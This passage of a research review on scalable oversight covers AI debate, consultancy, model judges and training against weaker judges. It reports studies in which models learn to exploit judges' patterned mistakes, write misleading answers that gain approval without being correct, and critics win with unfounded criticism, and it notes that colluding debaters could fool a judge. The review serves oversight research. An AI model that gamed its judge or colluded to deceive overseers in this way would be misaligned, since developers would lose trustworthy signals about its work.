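| Always the stronger model's answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Judges did much better with a debate than alone, but the gain came from learning which two answers the experts proposed, one of which is always right in this test. The arguments themselves added nothing on average, because judges could have done as well by tossing a coin between the two answers, which would give 50%. Two consultants who never saw each other's arguments were more useful than a debate.

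Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set, but the judge contributed almost nothing. The two experts came to agree on nearly every question, and the judge accepted their agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases Jiang and colleagues counted. The method therefore depends on how well the experts settle their disputes. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did this badly on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. After their discussion, the judges were right only about 38% of the time, although Claude Sonnet 4 had started with the right answer on 64% of these questions.

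On average, a judge would have done slightly better by always accepting the stronger model's answer, though someone would first have to identify that model, for instance by testing both on a small set of questions with known answers. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are trying to find the truth, and say that neither method protects against a dishonest one. The experts' agreement would therefore be weak evidence for an overseer worried about deception.

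Disagreement resolution had its largest advantage over debate with the weakest judges. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts, it beat debate by 6.3 points for those judges, but debate was about 3 points better for the two stronger groups. A judge needs some ability of its own to benefit from an argument between experts.

### People who start with the wrong belief

A judge who lacks a document usually knows that something is missing, but a judge with a mistaken belief may not realize it is wrong. In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues studied the second case in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which covers 507 human judgments in five experiments.

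The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One topic was supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks such planes never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s only encouraged early research, when in fact it restricted existing planes. About half of the participants in each experiment began with a false general belief like this one.

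Each participant first chose between two statements, then read a debate about them and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of at most 100 words each. It had no hidden document, and no tool verified what it wrote. A separate group took part in a consultancy instead.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

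The improvement after debate is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028), while consultancy made no significant difference. But the debate group had only 92 people, and its accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing. Correct answers rose from 38 to 53. If everyone had ignored the debate and guessed at random the second time, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, because its standard error is about 5 points. The 9-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance, because its standard error is nearly 8 points.

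Two other groups in the study also improved after reading the same kind of debate, which strengthens the case for debate. One improved from 52.0% to 63.0% before discussing its answers with other people, and the other improved from 50.5% to 54.3% before discussing its answers with two models. Neither increase was significant after correction for the number of tests. But when all three groups are combined, using the numbers of people inferred from the percentages, they improved from about 48% to 59%, which is harder to explain by guessing.

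The new beliefs may also have carried over to related questions. Another group read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, close to the 57.6% for people asked about the debated statement, but neither figure was significantly better than chance.

An earlier study by Rahman and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many already had firm opinions. Their verdicts were 4 to 10% more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Judges with mainstream beliefs improved by up to 15.2% on the COVID-19 claims. Sceptical judges who had started with the wrong view needed more help but improved by only 4.7%.

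Carro and colleagues saw larger overall gains than this, possibly because their participants were less accurate to begin with. It may also be easier to give up a false belief about the history of supersonic aircraft, since few people have strong feelings about it. Participants who were less confident before the debate did seem to gain more from it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

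### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight models. Most of the models could already answer the questions correctly when their instructions didn't assign them any beliefs.

| Model judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
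| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The five larger models still answered correctly far more often than the human judges, so the title's contrast between people and models is about improvement, not final accuracy. A judge that starts at 93% accuracy has little room to improve. Gemma-3-4B had much more room, but its accuracy after debate was close to chance.

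To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers told some models to take a false view of the topic but change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. Under these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The models had to choose between following the instructions and following the evidence, so their answers may be a poor guide to how a sincerely mistaken judge would behave.

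In the study by Rahman and colleagues, model judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without a persona. The models that Carro and colleagues told what to believe were only about as accurate as people, perhaps because those instructions overrode more of what the models knew than the personas did.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one, as the proposals for juries suggest. When people voted after reading a debate, with more confident people's votes counting for more, the group was right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Talking it over first did not help, as people's individual accuracy went from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it.

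Panels of models were not significantly more accurate with seven judges than with three. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion mostly pushed the minority towards the majority. In panels of three, judges in the minority gave up a right answer in 26% of cases and a wrong one in 18%. When the panel had different models and personas, they gave up a right answer in 19% of cases and a wrong one in 26%, so discussion moved more minority judges towards the truth than away from it.

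Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when it has to overturn a belief. The other experiments broadly agree. Debate has given judges the passages they needed from a hidden text, and it seems to have taught people some facts about unfamiliar technologies. It has not reliably made up for a judge's inability to follow a calculation or a graduate-level scientific argument. It has corrected mistaken beliefs better in people than in models told to hold them. Nobody has yet tested people in this way on problems that take long chains of reasoning. No domain experts checked the statements that Carro and colleagues wrote.

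### How the comparison changes the conclusion

In most of these studies, researchers make the consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time to simulate a model that has learned to sound right whether or not it is. Kenton and colleagues warn that this probably makes consultancy easy for debate to beat. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person using an AI system today is usually in something like a consultancy, because they question a single model about its answer. But that model normally gives the answer it considers best, and may be right much more than half the time.

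Kenton and colleagues also tested consultants that chose which answer to defend. The judge was equally likely to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong, a balanced accuracy of 50%. When they instead let one debater choose its answer and made the other oppose it, the judge accepted right answers slightly less often but was much better at rejecting wrong ones.

This trade-off can make debate look better or worse than having no judge. Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly. In consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. In debate, the judge picks the correct side 84% of the time, whether the system argues for the right answer or the wrong one.

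| | All verdicts that are correct | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Consultancy | 87% | 60% | 75% |
| Debate | 84% | 84% | 84% |

A user who only wants as many right answers as possible should accept everything the system produces. A developer who trains the system on the judge's verdicts would prefer debate, because it leads the judge to reject most of the wrong answers. When researchers assign a consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, the accuracy they report is the judge's balanced accuracy. This measures how well the judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but not whether a user would do better by trusting the system.

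Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the usual debate experiments do not generalize to other oversight methods. They propose a common measure, the agent score difference, which is how much better an agent scores under a method when it tells the truth than when it deceives. If the score is the approval rate, the difference in the example above is 0 points for accepting everything, 50 for consultancy and 68 for debate. The measure suits oversight well because it shows what the method would reward, but even a high value does not show how often the system gives wrong answers that it believes.

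Nearly all of these experiments also guarantee that one debater is defending the right answer. Outside the laboratory, both may be wrong, and a judge that has to pick a winner will then approve an error. When Elasky and Nakasako allowed both sides to be wrong on coding tasks, reading a debate changed 21% of the judge's verdicts, and about three quarters of those changes were for the worse. Reading arguments from two consultants who did not respond to each other changed only 4.6% of verdicts.

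## What happens when a model is trained against a weaker judge?

In the debates described so far, nobody trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. When a model learns from verdicts, it gives more of the kinds of answers the judge approves, so the judge's mistakes influence which answers the judge sees next.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge approves 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and a model solves 20% of a set of hard problems. The judge then approves 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5% = 23% of the model's ordinary attempts. Suppose also that one answer in 1,000 is of an odd kind that is always wrong, but the judge approves 90% of these answers. They are so rare that they lower the judge's balanced accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

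Now suppose each round of training makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often the judge approves it. The odd kind makes up about half of all answers after five rounds and 98% after eight. By then the judge approves about 90% of the answers, though nearly all of them are wrong.

Kenton and colleagues found that when they trained on only a fifth of their questions, what a model learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new questions better than what it learned from the true answers. They suggest this is because a flaw in the judge may work on every question, while solving a problem often takes skills specific to that problem.

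Purely random mistakes would do less harm, since no kind of wrong answer would be rewarded more than any other, but real judges make mistakes that follow patterns. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), more accurate idealized monitors led to better performance after training, but realistic monitors did worse than this trend predicted, perhaps because their mistakes were patterned.

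### Which mistakes a model finds first

Even a judge that has the correct answer can fail in this way. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on math problems, using judges that compared each answer with a reference answer. The six judges they measured had a balanced accuracy of 93% to 99% on the model's ordinary answers.

Earlier research had identified 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges approve. The model wrote them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues planted examples in the data they used to prepare the model, then trained it against the judges. The model exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. It never did so on easy problems, or in three runs without planted examples.

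If the model produces a certain kind of wrong answer with probability p, the judge approves that kind with probability b, and each training step includes N answers, then this kind earns an average of

N × p × b

rewards per step. In all 12 runs, the model first exploited the kind with the highest value of this product. The kind that the judge approved most often came first in only six. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help to predict exploitation. The model exploited one judge with a score of 97.9% in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited another with a score of 93.3% in only one of three.

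Hard problems are riskier because the algorithm compares each answer with others to the same question. In a group of eight answers, of which the judge approves a share q, the algorithm reinforces each approved answer with a strength of

√[7(1 − q) / 8q].

This value is 1.9 when the judge approves 20% of the answers and 0.7 when it approves 64%. A wrongly approved answer therefore has more influence when the judge approves few others.

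In two runs, Lyu and colleagues fixed one flaw by blocking the kind of answer that the model had exploited first, but the model exploited another kind only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Because they planted the examples, their results are better evidence about which flaws a model will exploit than about how often models exploit flaws in ordinary training.

### More convincing without being more correct

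A judge without a reference answer may judge whether an answer looks right instead of whether it is right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer those it had approved. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning when it answered, to keep its accuracy low. After training, the judge approved 94% of the answers to test questions, up from 72%, but only about 20% of the answers were right, the same as before. The judge's balanced accuracy fell from about 66% to 53%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's approval rate did not inflate.

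The model's own accuracy limits how far approval can exceed it. If a share a of the answers is right, and the judge approves a share t of the right answers and b of the wrong ones, the difference between its approval rate and the model's accuracy is

at + (1 − a)b − a ≤ 1 − a.

When the model could reason at length, it was right 84% of the time, so the gap could not exceed 16 points. Zhou measured a gap of 9 points after training. Because the model's error rate limits the gap, the danger is greatest on tasks the model usually gets wrong.

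Adding judges from other model families gave little protection. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted an answer only if all three approved it. The panel passed 44% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, even though the model had trained against only the Qwen judge. When Zhou trained the model against the whole panel, the panel passed 73% of the model's wrong answers.

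Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one worked much better. A judge told to recompute the solution still approved 72% of wrong answers, but one that first had to write down its own answer approved only 1.2%. This judge could solve 93% of the problems when it was allowed to reason, so it hardly needed the model it was checking. The method does not help an overseer who cannot answer the question. On programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter judge also improved when it solved the problem first, but a smaller judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, got worse.

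### Stronger judges

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether better judges are harder to exploit, using 12 combinations of small models and judges on school mathematics. One of the weakest judges came to approve nearly everything, while the accuracy of the model trained against it fell from 33% to 2%. When the same model was trained against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, its accuracy stayed at 33%, and the judge's approval rate rose only from 47% to 58%.

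Judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones before training generally approved fewer wrong answers by the end. The difference in ability between the model and its judge did not clearly affect how soon exploitation began. But only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the model did. Wang's results are therefore weak evidence about judges that are much less capable than the models they judge.

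Better judges can also make exploitation harder to notice. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow general instructions that have no answer key, such as writing an essay. They treated the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120B, as correct, and used them to train smaller judges and later to evaluate the models trained against those judges.

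Models trained against smaller judges that scored without reasoning first eventually earned nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120B fell. Using larger judges of this kind, with up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this decline. When smaller judges reasoned before scoring, the models' scores from gpt-oss-120B kept rising as well.

When Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 examples of this apparent success, they found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to consistently write misleading responses that did not do what the user had asked. gpt-oss-120B failed to detect this even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to address the problem. The Llama model also scored 90% on a public test of creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5, even though the judge for that test, GPT-4.1, had played no part in the training.

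Testing the judges beforehand would not have shown that training against them would lead to very different results. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 0.86 for agreement with gpt-oss-120B, and the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Early attempts to help the judge

All of these judges had to assess answers alone. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried training a strong model to write solutions that a weaker model could check (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*). The strong model (the prover) had to convince the weaker one (the verifier), sometimes with correct solutions to school mathematics problems and sometimes with wrong ones. The researchers repeatedly retrained the verifier on these solutions.

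The verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but less accurate at judging the deceptive prover's. Retraining the verifier required the correct answers, which an overseer often lacks.

The same year, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win debates about stories that the judge could not read. The judge became somewhat more accurate as the debaters improved, but not when the researchers trained consultants, which try to persuade the judge without an opponent. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the training could not teach them to choose better ones.

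### Debate training at Google DeepMind

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported an experiment in which the proposer chose its own answer. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The proposer was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The proposer solved slightly fewer at first but soon solved more.

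In the baseline, the judge read the proposer's solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate condition, it also read a short critique. One model learned both roles, and if the proposer earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r. In a third condition, an answer checker rewarded solutions that matched the true answer, which showed roughly how well training could work with a perfect judge. The table shows accuracy on problems not used in training.

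| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Stays close to the peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. In the baseline, the reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall, and the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. With debate, the correlation took much longer to decline.

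Debate raised peak accuracy by only two percentage points, in an experiment with three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but note that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The difference after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without true answers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so does not know when to stop training.

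Debate took more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only half the training went into writing solutions. Simpler changes to the baseline did not work. Having the judge choose between two solutions sped up exploitation, and making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered accuracy.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. When trained against this judge alone, the proposer learned to exploit it faster. One critique helped, but the judge often believed false criticisms. Its verdicts stayed most reliable when the proposer could also write a rebuttal. The proposer's accuracy then nearly matched its accuracy with the normal judge and one critique. In early experiments with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal had not helped further.

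The weakened judge probably could not solve most of the problems itself, so this is some of the best evidence that other models' arguments can make up for a judge's lack of ability during training. Judging improved even though the rebuttals from both sides often relied on pressure and exaggeration as well as mathematics.

In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy reached about the same peak as before. They call this a mild test because a model that had learned a harmful goal might not give it up as easily. In a separate account of the work, Kenton and colleagues say that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win. Two models that already shared a harmful goal could cooperate to fool the judge.

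### Keeping the critic from exploiting the judge

The critic is another model that can learn to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized the critic for going over. All three limits gave similar results. They believe that players in debate training will end up exploiting the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

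A 150-word limit is too short to explain some errors, but asking the critic to be honest did not work as a substitute. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and another told it to argue against every solution, but after training the critic behaved the same way under both. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

Kenton and colleagues accept some dishonesty from the critic because developers would use only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who has to argue one side of a case whatever the truth. Accepting this dishonesty is reasonable as long as false criticism does not obscure real errors, but it would be a poor choice if the overseer also wanted to read the critiques.

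The researchers also tested whether the critic could learn to help the judge more. It learned to classify solutions well when rewarded for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic needs to know more than the judge, but a critic that does may still be unable to convince the judge of what it knows.

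### Better answers from a worse judge

In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer's solutions improved, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones because the critic had learned to win with unfounded criticism.

A proposer can improve even as its judge becomes less accurate, because training depends on which answers earn more reward. Suppose a judge approves 10% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. A right answer then earns ten times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so the proposer can keep learning, although a person who relied on the judge's verdicts would reject most of the right answers. The danger is that this difference in reward may disappear or reverse as the critic improves.

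Several differences between the two experiments could explain why the judge held up better at Google DeepMind. Wells and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 proposer that could already solve most of their problems, which came from an easier collection. They limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words, which left it more room to improve. Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems, on which both the proposer and the critic still had much to learn. They also limited the length of critiques. Wells and colleagues' results are preliminary and come from single runs, so it is unclear which differences mattered most.

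### Selection as a cheap substitute for training

Training runs are expensive, so Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) imitated them by selecting from a large set of samples. For each question they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew n of its solutions at random and kept the one the judge scored highest. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best, this procedure picks the one with rank k with probability

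(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

Taking the judge's top choice from ten draws out of 50 solutions yields its overall favourite 18% of the time. More draws put more pressure on the judge. The researchers could put pressure on the critic in the same way, by favouring critiques that lowered the judge's score.

The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, the judges were weaker open models, and the 28 questions were ones Sonnet usually got wrong. On programming problems, selecting for the judge's approval made the answers less accurate, and adding a critic reversed this. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming problems and on logic puzzles, but it lowered accuracy on formal proofs in Lean, where letting the proposer think longer helped more than debate did.

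Putting pressure on the critic brought no clear gain over using it unchanged. Kenton and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in preliminary training runs, where the proposer did no better than the baseline when the critic did not learn. Both results could be right, because choosing among 50 solutions gives a proposer little opportunity to discover a fixed critic's weaknesses, and a trick that works on one question cannot spread to others. A long training run lets the proposer discover those weaknesses and reuse the tricks on other questions. Arcadia Alignment also warns that its samples were too few to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

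### A failed attempt at prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate is meant to stop a dishonest debater from hiding an error where nobody can find it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to debate this way on reading comprehension questions, with a larger model checking the final claims. The estimator's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate, and the prover hardly changed. The prover also divided claims into subclaims that had little to do with them.

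Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory need not lead to good strategies in training. That may be true, but their experiment provides little evidence about this protocol. In the main runs, which used the smallest model, they updated the prover only every fifth iteration for up to 100 iterations, or at most about 20 times. A prover that cannot write sensible subclaims cannot use the honest or dishonest strategies in the theory. The debates were also too short to contain the kind of hidden error that the protocol was designed for.

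### What mathematics and code can show about other tasks

Researchers mostly use mathematics and programming tasks because they can check the results without trusting the judge. Liu and colleagues had no such check, and rising scores from a stronger judge misled them until they read the outputs. Kenton and colleagues also suggest using a stronger judge, in their case to evaluate debate on tasks without known answers. People would still have to read a sample of the outputs, because an answer that fools one judge often fools another.

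Failures on mathematics probably carry over to other tasks better than successes do. A judge can check a solution by working through it, so if the judge fails during training on mathematics, it is unlikely to do better at assessing research plans or political advice. Success may not carry over because a critic can show that a calculation is wrong by pointing to one line, but a dispute about whether a research plan is promising may have no such line. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones on such tasks.

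The mathematics problems may have made debate look worse than it is, because the judge had to rule on the final answer, and a solution with an error can still end with the right number. A judge that confirmed the critic's objection might therefore still have had to solve the problem. A less capable judge could suffice on tasks where a single confirmed error is enough to reject the work.

Programming is only partly a task with known answers. Tests can show that a program gives the right output on certain inputs, but not that other programmers can maintain it. A debate that improves test results may leave qualities like maintainability unchanged or make them worse, and the experiments above would not detect this.

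Forecasts and proposals for experiments could provide a more demanding test. Nobody knows the right answer when the judge has to decide, but later events or results reveal it. Researchers could train a model against a judge on such questions and compare the judge's verdicts with what happened. This would be slow and would still leave out questions of value, which no later event settles.

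## Does the advantage last as the system becomes more capable?

A developer may keep the same judge for a year or more while the systems it checks improve. A more capable system makes fewer mistakes, but the mistakes it still makes may be ones the judge cannot spot. Whether the judge keeps its local advantage depends on where that advantage comes from.

### Elo ratings

Chess players measure differences in ability with Elo ratings. If two players have ratings A and B, the first player's expected share of wins is

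1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

With a 400-point lead, the exponent is −1, so the stronger player should win 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91% of games. With a 200-point lead, the stronger player should win 76%.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used these ratings to estimate how an overseer's chances change as its disadvantage in ability grows. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then had the models play several games between an overseer and an opponent, and rated each model separately in each role. A model can therefore have a low general rating and still be a strong overseer in one game.

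They expected a model's rating in the game to depend on its general ability rating in three stages. The game rating is flat for models too weak to play at all, rises in a straight line above some threshold, and becomes flat again once models play perfectly, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. Models that wrote programs to play a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. The final plateau helps an overseer that has mastered its check, because a more capable opponent gains no further advantage.

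### Four games

The main experiments covered debate and three other games. In Mafia, a party game, villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In another game, the overseer looks for planted flaws in code, and in the last, the overseer tries to contain an AI system in a role-played scenario.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
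|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises steeply | Rises | 13.5% |
| Flaws in code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Containment | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate has the highest success rate but is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Random players almost never win the other games, so the ranking is weak evidence of which method works best.

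The slopes for debate are more encouraging. On three of the four question sets, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no more successful at misleading them. This may be because the honest debater improves along with the dishonest one. The result fits the modest gains in accuracy that Kenton and colleagues saw with stronger debaters in 2024. However, Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each set.

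The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond any gap the researchers tested. All of these models are now outdated.

### Chains of overseers

For the success rates in the table, Engels and colleagues also assume that developers can close a large gap in several smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so the researchers multiply the chances of success at each step and choose the number of steps that gives the highest product.

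For example, suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. Suppose also that the target system is 800 points ahead of the overseer in general ability.

| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
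|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are better than one, but eight create too many opportunities to fail. If the overseer had no advantage at equal ability, extra steps would only lower its chance of success.

The calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue without levelling off and that failures at different steps are independent. It also assumes that a model becomes a trustworthy overseer once it has passed its own check. But a flaw that one overseer misses could carry over to the next and make every later step less reliable. Even 33% would be far too low for a dangerous system. For comparison, Engels and colleagues note that US regulators want the risk of core damage at a nuclear reactor to be below one in 10,000 per year.

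### How trained judges age

Judges find it easier to approve a stronger model's right answers but harder to catch its wrong ones. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports this pattern in a test of 15 judges on answers from 15 models. Wrong answers from weaker models are easier to reject because the written reasoning contradicts itself more often.

Developers can train a judge for its task, but that training may go out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, 2026) used three methods to train three open models to pick the right answer from a pair. Some judges learned from the answers of older models that solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and others from the answers of newer models that solved 42% to 50%.

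All nine judges trained on older answers were less accurate on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on newer answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Eight of the nine judges trained this way were more accurate on newer answers than on older ones. This suggests that the original judges lost accuracy largely because the newer answers were unfamiliar, not because such answers are always harder to judge.

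Developers may not have to train a new judge from scratch for each new model. When Singh and colleagues gave three of the older judges further training on newer answers, two came within a percentage point of judges trained only on those answers, and the third was 3.3 points behind. New questions were often a bigger problem than new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training, by up to 10.2 points.

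Retraining again depends on correct verdicts, which a developer may lack once a system outperforms everyone who could label its work.

An older judge might still detect changes in a system's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that if a judge makes the same errors on two versions of a model, those errors cancel out in the comparison. The judge then need not be as capable as either version. This does not work for changes in the judge's blind spots or for models that behave differently when they recognize a test.

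A judge may not make errors at the same rate on both versions, though. Suppose the old version of a system is wrong 20% of the time and the judge catches 80% of its wrong answers, while the new version is wrong 25% of the time and the judge catches only half. If the judge never rejects a right answer, it rejects 16% of the old version's answers and 12.5% of the new one's, so the new version looks better even though it is wrong more often.

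### Shared blind spots

An overseer's accuracy alone does not determine how many of a particular system's errors it can catch. Suppose a system gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and the overseer, answering alone, gets 20 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the overseer knows the right answer to about eight of the ten questions the system missed. But if the overseer also gets nine of those ten wrong, it can correct only one, even though its overall accuracy is still 80%.

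Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice would give 33%. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

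*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a more recent test, in which models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. A vote cannot identify that model when most of the others are wrong, but an overseer who could look up the relevant law might.

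Kim and colleagues also used single models as judges, treating each model's answers as the answer key. These judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. In training, a judge like this would reward a stronger system for copying its errors.

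Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are after allowing for their accuracy. Their measure resembles Cohen's kappa. In a simplified version, two independent models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is

(0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.71.

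Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). Across 130 models, more accurate models were more similar to each other, so this problem may get worse as models improve.

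A weaker overseer can be more useful if its mistakes differ from those of the system it checks. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task. Before this training, the larger models were 75.1% accurate and the smaller ones 79.2%, so the smaller models had a local advantage. Training raised the larger models' accuracy to 82.5%. They generally gained more when their errors before training had overlapped less with the smaller models' errors.

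### When both debaters know the same things

Shared knowledge also limits what two debaters can add to each other's answers. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, derives a formula for this. Let K be the score, between 0 and 1, of the best answer that the stronger debater could find alone, and let η be the value of the relevant knowledge that only the other debater has. The gain from debate is

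Δ = √(K² + η²) − K.

The formula represents knowledge as directions in space. What only the second debater knows is at right angles to what the first knows, so the two combine by the Pythagorean theorem.

| K | η | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.706 |

A little private knowledge adds almost nothing when the first debater already knows most of what matters, but when the first debater knows little, the gain is nearly the full value of what the second knows. Two copies of the same model have no private knowledge, so in this theory they gain nothing from debating.

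In the debate training by Kenton and colleagues, however, one model played both roles, and its critiques still made the judge more reliable. The two results are compatible because Young assumes a judge who always recognizes the better answer, so a critic has no mistakes to correct. The formula therefore describes how much debaters can improve an answer, but not how much they can help a weaker judge assess it. It still points to a limit, because a debate is unlikely to expose a false claim if neither debater knows it is false.

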